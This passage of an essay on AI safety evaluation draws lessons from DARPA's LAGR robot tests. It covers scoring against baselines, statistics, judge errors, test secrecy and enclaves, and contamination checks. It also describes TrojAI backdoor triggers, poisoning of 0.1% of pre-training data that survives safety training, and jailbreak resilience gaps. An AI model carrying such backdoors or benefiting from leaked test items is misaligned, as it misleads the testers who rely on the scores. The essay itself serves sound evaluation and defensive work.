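An AI equivalent of the baseline would be an open-weight model with fixed settings and either no added safety measure or a simple published one. Testers would run it on every new set of test cases. If it failed on 30% of the January cases and 45% of the February cases, the February set was probably harder.

Copying the ratio would not work well, because safety scores are much closer to their maximum. Suppose the baseline answers safely 90% of the time. A safety measure that prevents four out of five of the baseline's failures would raise the score to 98%, a ratio of only 1.09, and a perfect measure would reach only 1.11.

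Headroom closed avoids this problem by asking how much of the possible improvement a measure achieves. If S is the share of test cases that a system handles safely, then

H = (S_measure − S_baseline) / (S_perfect − S_baseline).

In the example, the measure gains 8 points out of a possible 10, so it closes 80% of the headroom. When a perfect score is 1, we can replace each S with 1 − F, where F is the failure rate, and get

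H = (F_baseline − F_measure) / F_baseline = 1 − F_measure / F_baseline.

So headroom closed is the same thing as the relative fall in the failure rate.

Headroom closed can take extreme values when the starting model is already very safe. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, DPO cut the Llama model's failure rate on plainly harmful instructions from 9.5% to 1.8%, closing 81% of the headroom. On Qwen3.5-4B, DPO raised the failure rate from 0.4% to 9.0%, so the score is minus 2,150%. Averaging the two scores gives about minus 1,030%, which describes neither model. Adding up the failures on both models before computing the score gives minus 9%, a more sensible summary, though it still doesn't show that DPO helped one model and harmed the other.

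### Two labs and four ways to pick a winner

The choice of score can decide which lab looks better. Suppose lab A's safety measure cuts its own model's failure rate from 40% to 10%, and lab B's cuts its own model's from 8% to 1.6%. These figures are invented, and for now assume that both labs used the same test.

| Score | Lab A | Lab B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 30 points | 6.4 points | A |
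| Headroom closed (relative reduction) | 75% | 80% | B |
| Odds ratio | 6.0 | 5.3 | A |
| Final failure rate | 10% | 1.6% | B |

The odds of failure are the number of failures per success. Lab A's odds fell from 40/60 to 10/90, a factor of 6.0, and lab B's fell from 8/92 to 1.6/98.4, a factor of 5.3.

A customer choosing between the finished products needs the final failure rate. Someone counting the failures prevented would prefer the absolute reduction, which is 300 per thousand test cases for A's measure and 64 for B's. Both figures are of little help in deciding which measure a third lab should adopt. That decision requires a guess about what each measure would do on a different model, and the relative reduction and the odds ratio correspond to two different guesses.

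If A's measure always removes 75% of failures, it would cut the failure rate of B's model from 8% to 2.0%, which is worse than the 1.6% B achieved. If it always divides the odds of failure by 6, it would cut the rate to 1.4%, which is better. The first assumption would fit a filter that catches a fixed share of dangerous answers, and the second might fit training that makes a model somewhat more cautious about everything. We can't tell from the published figures which is right. A's absolute reduction of 30 points can't be applied to B's model, because that model's failure rate starts at only 8%.

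A shared platform removes most of this argument. When both measures start from the same model and face the same test, they start from the same failure rate. All four scores then rank them in the same order, because each score improves whenever the final failure rate falls, so a lab can't improve its rank by choosing a flattering formula. The scores can still differ on the size of the gap, and on the order once testers average over several models.

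### How many test cases a comparison needs

Some differences are only luck. If a system fails on 10% of 200 prompts, the standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

Headroom closed is less certain still, because it combines two measured rates. Even if labs A and B had each used 1,000 prompts both before and after, the 95% interval would be roughly 69% to 80% for A's 75% and roughly 66% to 88% for B's 80%. B's five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

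Low failure rates make comparisons expensive. Suppose two measures tested on lab B's model close 60% and 80% of the headroom, leaving failure rates of 3.2% and 1.6%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed on each side is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.032 × 0.968 + 0.016 × 0.984) / (0.032 − 0.016)² ≈ 1,430.

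If the same two measures cut failures by the same proportions on lab A's model, they would leave failure rates of 16% and 8%, and about 255 prompts for each measure would be enough to tell them apart. Testers need far fewer prompts when the baseline fails often, so they should prefer hard prompts and a baseline that isn't already very safe.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 143 dangerous requests and rewords each one ten times. If the correlation between rewordings of the same request is 0.3, each prompt adds less information, and the tester needs about 5,300 prompts instead of 1,430. Running both measures on the same prompts reduces the number needed, since a request that defeats one measure often defeats the other. In the most favourable case, where every prompt that defeats the better measure also defeats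 the weaker one, about 480 shared prompts would be enough.

### Reference systems in AI safety tests

AILuminate, a family of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, already scores chatbots against a reference system. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested so far. The main test sends single prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, and a group of evaluator models classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's score as the percentage of its answers that violate the rules, and divides this by the reference system's score to get a relative ratio.

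| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

This is close to the inverse of LAGR's baseline ratio, since a lower number is better. One minus the ratio is also the share of headroom closed, measured from the reference system, so a grade of Very Good means closing at least half the headroom. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models have earned Good or Very Good. None had been graded Excellent when MLCommons released its draft jailbreak test, which has its own results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

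Ghosh and colleagues choose their reference differently from LAGR's baseline. They take the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and use the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. They expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard for everyone. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether a product is good by today's standards, but it makes progress harder to follow. If a chatbot gives violating answers 3% of the time and the reference does so 4% of the time, the ratio is 0.75 and the chatbot is graded Good. If a later reference reaches 1%, the ratio becomes 3 and the same chatbot is graded Poor. MLCommons ties each official score to a release version, so readers can see which reference applied, but grades from different versions aren't comparable without a conversion.

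A bigger difference is that AILuminate has no common platform. It grades each product as a whole, so the grade measures the model and its safeguards together. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* counts any change to the model, system prompt, filters or settings as a new system.

The draft jailbreak test adds a second kind of baseline, the system's own score under ordinary conditions. MLCommons calls the drop in score under attack the Resilience Gap, and found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary test. Reports of the gap should include both scores, because a smaller gap doesn't always mean a safer system. A chatbot that goes from 30% violating answers to 35% under attack has a smaller gap than one that goes from 1% to 8%, but the first is much less safe in both conditions.

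### Reporting results before and after

For a single company's model, the natural baseline is the same model without its safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has argued that companies should publish results with and without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can look safe just because it doesn't know anything dangerous, and its safeguards may then be too weak for the company's next, more knowledgeable model. A company that tests only the model with safeguards also won't know how much harm would follow if someone got past them.

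Their case study covered four models that were prominent at the time. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three with fewer than 15%. On refusals alone, o1 and Gemini would have been in the same group, but o1 scored far higher on the knowledge questions, so a thief who stole its weights would have gained more. The study's two risk thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary and meant only as illustrations.

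Before-and-after figures would supply the F_baseline needed to calculate headroom closed, but each company would still choose what "before" means. A company can switch off a filter to get a baseline, but it can't switch off safety training. It might instead test the model as it was after pre-training, or after it had learned to follow instructions, or it might train a special version to refuse less. Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models without clearly defining the term. A worse starting point would make a company's safeguards seem to close more headroom. LAGR avoided this problem because DARPA chose the starting point and gave it to everyone.

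Labs more often compare a new model with their own previous one, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). That shows whether the lab has improved, but not how it compares with its rivals. A common baseline shows both, provided every lab's system and the baseline take the same test.

### Errors by the judge

DARPA could time a robot with a clock, but deciding whether an answer is unsafe takes judgement, and most large tests leave this to another AI model. Ghosh and colleagues think mistakes by their evaluator are probably the largest source of error in AILuminate. They designed it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it flags many safe ones. They argue that the reference system's score contains the same bias, which greatly reduces the effect on grades.

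The reduction is only partial, because a ratio cancels only errors that multiply both scores, and false alarms add to them. Suppose the evaluator catches every unsafe answer but also wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A reference system that actually fails 2% of the time would then score 2.98%, and a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time would score about 1.5%. The true ratio is 0.25, which would be graded Very Good, but the measured ratio is just over 0.50, which is graded Good. No system could be graded Excellent with this evaluator, since even a perfect one would appear to fail 1% of the time. MLCommons keeps its evaluator's details confidential, so it is hard to know how far false alarms explain the absence of Excellent grades.

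Evaluator errors distort differences between scores much less. In the same example, the true gap between the two systems is 1.5 points and the measured gap is 1.49. Headroom closed can also resist these errors if the testers replace the perfect score of 1 with the best score the evaluator would actually award, which is 0.99 in this case. Lab B's fall from 8% to 1.6% would then close 91% of the real headroom instead of 80%, and lab A's result would rise from 75% to 77%. People would have to check a sample of the evaluator's verdicts to make this correction.

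Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, separated the judge's influence from that of the model under test. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model (the auditor) plays a user and asks probing questions, the model under test (the target) answers, and a third model (the judge) grades the conversation for severity. They varied all three on eight Norwegian scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. The targets included ordinary models and copies altered so that they no longer refused requests. The scores separated the two groups well. Depending on the combination, an ordinary model's run outscored an altered copy's run with a probability of 0.89 to 1.00.

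The study then estimated how much of the variation in scores each role explained after accounting for the other two. The shares were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, and they needn't add up to 1 because they overlap. The judges seemed to disagree mostly about how harsh to be overall, so their disagreement should largely cancel when one target's score is subtracted from another's, although the study did not measure exactly how much. The auditors' influence does not cancel in the same way, because an auditor that asks more searching questions in effect sets a harder test, which may expose one target more than another.

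Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for a judge that misses serious failures. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the cases that a much stronger judge rated high or critical. The two largest local judges did so in about 10% of such cases. The number of runs also matters. A single run of an ordinary target differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9. The 0.9 understates the error because the nine runs were part of the ten.

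### Item response theory as an alternative

A single baseline gives one rough figure for the difficulty of a whole test. Examiners who need to compare pupils who sat different papers use a finer method, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every question. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety tests. In their version, the probability that model m responds safely to prompt j is

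P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j))).

Here θ_m is the model's underlying safety, b_j is the difficulty of the prompt, and a_j is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Take a prompt with b = 0 and two models with θ = 0 and θ = 1. If a = 2, the models respond safely 50% and 88% of the time, so the prompt separates them well. If a = 0.5, they respond safely 50% and 62% of the time, and a tester would need many such prompts to distinguish them.

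The information a prompt gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of failing. A prompt that the model handles safely 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much. This is also why hard tests needed fewer prompts in the sample-size calculation.

The method can separate models whose ordinary scores are bunched together. On a set of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates deserve some caution because a model that scores 99.9% has failed only once in 1,000 conversations, which is very little evidence.

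Spagliardi and colleagues chose the most informative prompts for each model, which let them use at least 80% fewer prompts wherever they could keep a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full test. On one test of 5,694 prompts they cut the number by 99.9%, to about six. But they checked the rankings on only ten models at a time, and a shortened test could swap first with second, third with fourth, and so on, and still have a rank correlation of 0.94. That is good enough to sort strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to decide between two leading labs, whose models are likely to rank next to each other.

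To link one month's test to the next, testers would need several frozen reference models, ranging from weak to strong, instead of one baseline. Since θ for those models is already known, testers could use their answers to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each new prompt, then place every lab's system on the old scale. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted each test separately and did not try this. They doubt that a single scale makes sense across existing safety tests, which cover very different harms. Monthly tests written to one specification would be more alike, but the statistical model still assumes that safety is one quantity. If measure P is better on one kind of request and measure Q on another, a single θ will hide this.

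### What a safety score leaves out

Average speed worked as a single score for LAGR because most mistakes slowed the robot down. A robot that hit a tree had to back up, and one that treated safe ground as dangerous took long detours or never reached the goal. But a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a typical safety test. MLCommons acknowledges that its AILuminate benchmark doesn't measure usefulness and that a system could pass by saying nothing useful, though it thinks such systems are rare.

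A fair comparison therefore needs at least two more numbers. One is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system turns down. The other is lost capability, the fall in its scores on ordinary tasks such as mathematics or coding, which the study of automated researchers also checked. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training aimed at one goal of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. General ability can also fall sharply, as it did when Ma and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen3.5-9B.

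The three numbers are best reported separately, because the right weights for combining them depend on who uses the system and for what. Suppose the baseline fails on 10% of harmful requests. Measure C prevents 80% of those failures and refuses 2% of harmless requests, while measure D prevents 95% and refuses 20%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then in a million requests D prevents 15 more failures than C and refuses about 180,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 12,000 for each additional failure prevented. That many needless refusals might be justified if the failures would have helped someone build a biological weapon, but clearly not if they would only have produced tasteless jokes.

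A simpler rule would set limits in advance, for example at most 2% over-refusal and one point of lost capability. It would then compare headroom closed only among the measures that stay within those limits. Labs would still argue about the limits, but before anyone had seen the results. The limits should also exempt knowledge that a measure removes on purpose, such as how to make nerve agents.

### When to replace the baseline

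DARPA kept the same baseline for the whole of LAGR, so later scores can be compared with earlier ones. A frozen AI model used as a baseline can also show when the testers' own judge or software has changed. Its weights can't change, so if its score on an old test shifts by more than chance allows, the cause must be the judge or software. The baseline should be an open-weight model because the testers can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a model it offers only online.

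A fixed baseline eventually becomes uninformative as it ages. As safety measures improve, testers will write harder tests, and an old baseline may fail almost everything. Suppose it fails on 98% of one test and 99% of the next, while a good modern measure fails on 5% and then 20%. The second test was harder for the modern measure, but the baseline's failure rate barely changes. Headroom closed is then little more than one minus the modern measure's failure rate. A pass mark such as DARPA's 10% margin over the baseline would also mean little, because everyone would clear it. LAGR's baseline may have been approaching this point on courses where it got stuck until a person freed it, since its time then depended partly on how soon someone stepped in.

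A workable rule might be to replace the baseline once its failure rate has been above 90% or below 10% on two tests in a row. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but they are based on the P(1 − P) term in the information formula, which is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and only 0.02 at 98%. In LAGR, the system that NIST assembled from the teams' best code was a good candidate to replace the baseline. It would have given all the teams a stronger starting point and a more demanding reference.

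The testers would run the old and new baselines side by side for several tests and work out the conversion between them. Suppose the new baseline has 40% as many failures as the old one, and a lab's measure has 50% as many as the new one. The measure then has 20% as many failures as the old baseline and closes 80% of the original headroom. Each replacement adds error to the converted scores, and the conversion holds only if the ratio between the two baselines' failures stays roughly the same from test to test. If that ratio varies widely during the overlap, the testers should start a new series instead of converting the old scores.

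## Keeping the tests secret from the developers

A baseline can only show how hard a course is if nobody has practised there. A program that had memorised the route would easily beat the baseline, even if it had not improved on any other course. DARPA guarded against this mainly by laying out a new course for every LAGR test, usually at Fort Belvoir but sometimes in New Hampshire or Texas. According to Jackel and colleagues, it chose these places for their varied terrain and vegetation. The teams sent in their code, so they didn't need to visit a course before their programs drove it.

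Each program ran a course three times, so the course was new only on the first run. The system that Albus and colleagues built at NIST saved the path from a successful run, cut out the loops and detours, and could follow the shorter path next time. LAGR allowed this because it was about learning, but the same ability would have spoiled the next month's scores if DARPA had reused the course. DARPA used a new course each month, so it could give every team the full logs afterwards without compromising later tests.

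### Old boards and familiar paths

In Learning Locomotion, the companion programme in which four-legged robots crossed terrain boards, the boards were too expensive to make new ones every month. DARPA scanned each board by laser and gave the robot the exact shape of the surface, while cameras around the board tracked the robot's position. A team that already had the board could therefore have worked out a fixed series of steps at home and replayed it in the test. To prevent this, DARPA used each new board in a test before sending it to the teams for practice. When it had no new board, it usually ran the course across an old one in a different direction, or tilted the board.

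Turning a board stops a robot from succeeding by repeating a fixed series of steps, but the team still knows every bump. Similarly, when AI testers reword an old prompt, memorising the exact text no longer helps a model, but a model that has learned to recognise that particular request may still do better than it would on a new one.

Even when a course was wholly new, teams could prepare for features that recurred across the tests. NIST's robot told ground from obstacles partly by colour. It assumed that the patch just ahead of its wheels, one metre wide and two metres long, was safe to drive on, recorded the mixture of red and green there, and looked for similar colours further away. The program built most of these colour models as it drove, but it could also load some in advance for mulch paths, white lime paths and orange plastic fences, which Albus and colleagues said "commonly appear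 in the LAGR tests".

This was probably within the rules, and a robot that recognises fences is better than one that doesn't. But people put down lime paths and orange fences when they build a test course, and most woods have neither. The stored colours should have helped more in LAGR's tests than in open country, though Albus and colleagues don't report by how much. LAGR's stated aim was to get away from hand-tuned programs that work only in limited surroundings, and a ready-made model of an orange fence goes slightly against that aim.

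A safety test can have the same weakness even if its prompts are new each month, because the same few writers may be producing them from the same list of dangerous topics, with the same favourite ways of disguising harmful requests. A developer that had seen last year's prompts could train its model on thousands of imitations and so prepare it for this year's without seeing them. Changing the writers would be the closest equivalent to DARPA's change of site.

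### When the questions go to the developer

In LAGR, developers sent their code to the testers. A company that sells access to a closed model usually runs it on its own servers, so testers have to send their test to the company. According to Google DeepMind (2026), either outside testers have had to give the company their prompts, or the company has had to give them its weights.

A company can ruin a secret test without cheating. Suppose its staff find requests for nerve-gas recipes in the server records. They have a good reason to train the model to refuse such requests, whether a criminal or a tester sent them. That training would be ordinary safety work, but if the requests came from a tester, it would also ruin the test.

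There are several ways around the problem, and they differ in who has to reveal what.

| Arrangement | What the developer reveals | What the tester reveals | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester receives the weights | Weights, to the tester | Nothing | The developer trusts the tester's security |
| No-retention agreement | Nothing | Prompts, to the developer | The tester trusts the developer to delete the prompts and not train on them |
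| Trusted intermediary | Weights, to the intermediary | Prompts, to the intermediary | Both trust the intermediary |
| Secure hardware | Nothing | Nothing | Both trust the chip maker and the software |
| Each test used once | Nothing | Prompts, to the developer | The tester trusts the developer until the scores are in |

With an open-weight model, the tester already has the weights and can run any test in private. Giving a tester the weights of the best closed models raises the same commercial and security objections that stop companies from sharing weights with one another, although a government tester would at least not be a competitor. Using an intermediary reduces the number of people who see both the weights and the tests, but the intermediary becomes a very attractive target for thieves.

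A no-retention agreement is the cheapest remedy but the hardest to enforce. The tester can't inspect the company's records, and a slightly better score the next year wouldn't prove that the company had kept the prompts, since scores can improve for many reasons. The agreement would also have to ban more than training on the prompts, because a company could test several versions of its model on them and release the one that scores best.

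Using each test only once is closest to what LAGR did. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, argue for a sealed exam of this kind because scores on existing tests can reflect accidental exposure to the questions or a developer's efforts to do well on one particular test. The obstacle is producing enough new prompts. Telling apart two strong safety measures took about 1,430 prompts in the earlier example, so monthly tests would need about 17,000 a year. But every company could take the same test, even on different days, as long as they didn't share the prompts with one another.

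### Testing inside secure hardware

Secure hardware is the only arrangement in the table under which neither side shows its secret to anyone. It relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory stays encrypted so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running inside. The developer checks this statement before releasing the key to its weights, and the tester does the same before releasing the key to the prompts. The model then answers the prompts inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

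In August 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial with its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes in detail. AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts. Each side used OpenMined's program, PySyft, to submit its material, approve the other's and run the test, all in enclaves on Google's cloud. This was done without the testers seeing the model's weights or Google seeing the prompts.

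This is a real improvement on promises. The testers no longer had to rely on Google's discretion, but they still depended on its engineering, because Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. A cloud run by someone else would be more convincing. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models and was old by August 2026, so the trial is weak evidence of what the method would cost with the largest models.

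The approval step matters because a test program could be written to hide the model's weights in its results, and a model server could be written to leak the test prompts. Each side therefore has to read the other's code or get someone to read it. If only scores leave the enclave, the tester also can't have people check the answers afterwards for mistakes by the automatic judge.

The trial tested a model only through its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes enclaves that would also give testers selected signals from inside the model, through a standard interface, while limiting how much information could leave. Under this design, which is so far only a proposal, an outsider could test, without holding the weights, a monitor that reads a closed model's activations.

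### TrojAI, where the code still went to the tester

The closest precedent in AI for LAGR's blind tests is TrojAI, a programme on sabotaged models that IARPA started in 2020. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. In the first rounds, for example, a coloured shape on a picture of a road sign made the model misread the sign. The teams wrote programs, called detectors, that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan.

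*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the testing worked. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and everything it needs to run, and uploaded it. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each one to an isolated virtual machine, cut off the internet connection, and ran the detector on models the team had never seen. The scores went on a public leaderboard. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, whereas a LAGR team had waited a month.

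NIST considered sending the hidden models to the teams instead, but decided against it because people could then have examined the models by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that worked on their own. The teams had to do extra engineering as a result. Research code often needs its author nearby to restart it, and this code had to run unattended on someone else's machine.

During the programme, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, in 27 sets. The models ranged from tiny networks that sort PDF files to language models with up to nine billion parameters. In most rounds, the testers published one group of models for training, hid a second group for the official test, and kept back a third group, the holdout, to check whether teams were learning about the test group by submitting repeatedly. They found no sign of this in the round they examined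 most closely.

Some teams fitted their detectors too closely to the published models. One team's first detector did poorly. Its next three did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden groups. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden groups, well enough to reach the pass mark. Anyone judging by the training models alone would have picked one of the middle three.

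TrojAI had a problem similar to the orange fences. In an early language-model round, the testers trained each trojan using fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model with that trojan would complete the phrase when given only the first word, which an ordinary model would hardly ever do. This made the trojans very easy to find, more because of the testers' method than because of how trojans work in general, and the testers changed the method.

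The models with trojans in the same round shared another feature, because the testers had admitted them only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. In a later check, the testers tried the best detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. On the official test, four detectors had always rated models with trojans as more suspicious than clean ones. Their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a very small sample, and the same change made little difference to most detectors in an earlier question-answering round. But keeping the official test models secret did nothing to expose this weakness, because every model with a trojan had met the 95% requirement.

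Reese and colleagues think the hidden tests were crucial to the programme. Of the methods for detecting trojans, looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger did better as models grew, but took far more computing. The researchers consider the older detection methods impractical for large language models, which accept too many possible inputs. They also know of no way to be sure that a repair has removed a trojan completely.

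The last year of TrojAI came closest to a contest between safety measures, because teams also submitted methods for repairing models. Each repair's score, called fidelity, was the share of the trojan's success rate it removed multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy it kept. If a repair cut a trigger's success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity would be 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The first factor is the same as headroom closed. On the image models, a method from SRI scored 0.97, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. A drawback of multiplying is that a repair that halves the trojan's success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, the same as one that removes the trojan completely but halves accuracy.

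TrojAI's arrangement would work for filters and most monitors. A company could send its filter to the tester in a software container, and the tester could run it in front of an open-weight model without internet access. The company would have to give the tester a copy of the filter, but not of its best model. The arrangement doesn't help with closed models, because NIST itself built or adapted every model in TrojAI.

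### Who can see the FrontierMath problems

The best-documented dispute about test secrecy involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but safety tests raise the same question of who holds the test. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% in the company's own demonstration, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. It became public only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

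According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch can test any company's model, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. Epoch was still finalising the holdout set when it published this explanation in January 2025, so outsiders could not yet have used the holdout to check o3's score.

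Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Epoch's later checks found no sign that OpenAI broke this agreement. The arrangement is still a poor model for a contest between companies, because one contestant holds most of the questions and the others hold none. DARPA never let one LAGR team practise on a course that it kept from the rest.

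Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct a test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, for a total of 42% of the set. All but 12 of the remaining problems are private. More readers might have caught some of these errors sooner, though the problems are so hard that few people could have checked them.

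Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P⁴Bench* that a private test requires the public to trust its organiser to check the problems, run the test and report the scores honestly. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. These could guard against a dishonest organiser, but they would do less about honest mistakes, because proof of correct scoring doesn't by itself show that the answer key is right. DARPA took the simpler approach of releasing the logs afterwards. A tester who uses each set of prompts only once can likewise publish them after the test.

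### How testers detect contamination

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines contamination broadly, to include both cases where test questions, answers or close variants were in the model's training data and cases where the model finds them during the test, for instance by browsing the web. Either way, the model scores better than it should.

In a safety test, contamination lowers the measured failure rate. Suppose a baseline fails on 20% of prompts and a safety measure cuts the true failure rate to 10%, closing 50% of the headroom. If 30% of the prompts have leaked and the model has learned to handle all of those safely, its measured failure rate is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%, and the safety measure seems to close 65% of the headroom. Comparing against the baseline doesn't correct for this, because the baseline's weights date from before the leak and its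 failure rate stays at 20%.

Testers can look for contamination by giving the model the beginning of a test question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. OpenAI recommends a similar check for whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. The result can be very clear when a model has trained repeatedly on the exact words, as the "mercury laboratory thermometer" models show. Those models also suggest that the check will fail when a model has trained on a question only once, or in translation, because it may have learned something useful from the question without being able to recite it.

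A developer can also search its training data for the test questions. Exact matches are easy to find, but paraphrases are harder, and outsiders can't search the data unless the developer lets them.

Another approach compares scores on questions the developer could have seen with scores on questions it couldn't. Epoch AI has done this for FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI then had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. It also had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, but solutions to only 237. The results below come from that page and from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

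| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

A contaminated model should do better in the first column. On Tier 4 both models did much worse there, and Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was no evidence of over-fitting. That seems right, but over-fitting is still possible. Gaps of 30 points in favor of the held-back problems suggest that those problems may simply be easier, which could mask a modest benefit from contamination.

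In Tiers 1–3, the difference is ten points in the direction contamination would produce. Epoch did not find it statistically significant. The held-back group has only 53 problems, so the 95% interval is wide, running from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 25 points in the direction contamination would produce. Reliably detecting a true ten-point difference would take nearly 400 problems in each group.

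A company that has seen neither group could supply the missing comparison. If its model also does 30 points better on the held-back Tier 4 problems, those problems are easier, and if its gap is larger than that, OpenAI's model may have had some help. In symbols, with p for the share of problems solved, the estimate of contamination is

(p_seen − p_unseen) for the suspect model − (p_seen − p_unseen) for the other model.

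An open-weight baseline could serve this purpose in a safety test, as long as its developer fixed the weights before anyone wrote the prompts. The tester would need many prompts, assigned at random to the old and new groups. In the invented example, distinguishing a 7% failure rate on old prompts from a 10% rate on new ones would take about 1,350 prompts in each group. A small difference might also have another cause, such as the model recognising the style of an old test.

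### Why nobody can list what a model has seen

DARPA knew every course it had used, so it could choose a new patch of woodland for a test. It could be nearly certain that no team's program had practised there, because a LAGR robot could only have driven where somebody had taken it.

A language model has no such list of places. Automatic programs collect much of its training text from the web. A test prompt can get in through a copy on another website, a translation, a forum discussion of the test, a research paper that quotes it as an example, or text written by another model that had already been exposed to it. Developers keep records of their main sources, but those records don't list everything the sources contain. Reese and colleagues say that the amount of data modern systems need all but guarantees that nobody can check every item. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish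 their training data, so having the weights isn't enough to establish whether a model was trained on the test prompts.

Research on trojans shows that a small share of a model's training data can matter, which gives some reason to think that a few stray test prompts could too. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering 0.1% of a model's pre-training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive the model's later safety training. For the simplest kind, 0.001% was enough. The attackers designed that data to have an effect, so a leaked test prompt would probably do much less.

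Testers can't go back and check what developers saw before a test, so the safest course is to have them submit their system before they can see it. DARPA had each team's code before the robot set off. Someone testing an AI model could record a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do, and only then write the prompts. Those prompts could not have been in the training data, although similar older requests might be. The tester would also have to switch off web access during the test or check afterwards what the model had looked up. An enclave can confirm that the model inside matches the fingerprint. On a company's ordinary servers, the tester can't confirm this, and the company could switch to a newer model between the fingerprinting and the test without anyone outside noticing.

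## Differences between the test setting and deployment

A secret test is of limited use if a system behaves differently once people start using it. LAGR mostly avoided this problem because its tests had a whole robot drive outdoors to a goal, which was very nearly the job DARPA wanted such robots to do. Glare, tall grass and flat batteries caused the same trouble in the tests as they would have in deployment.

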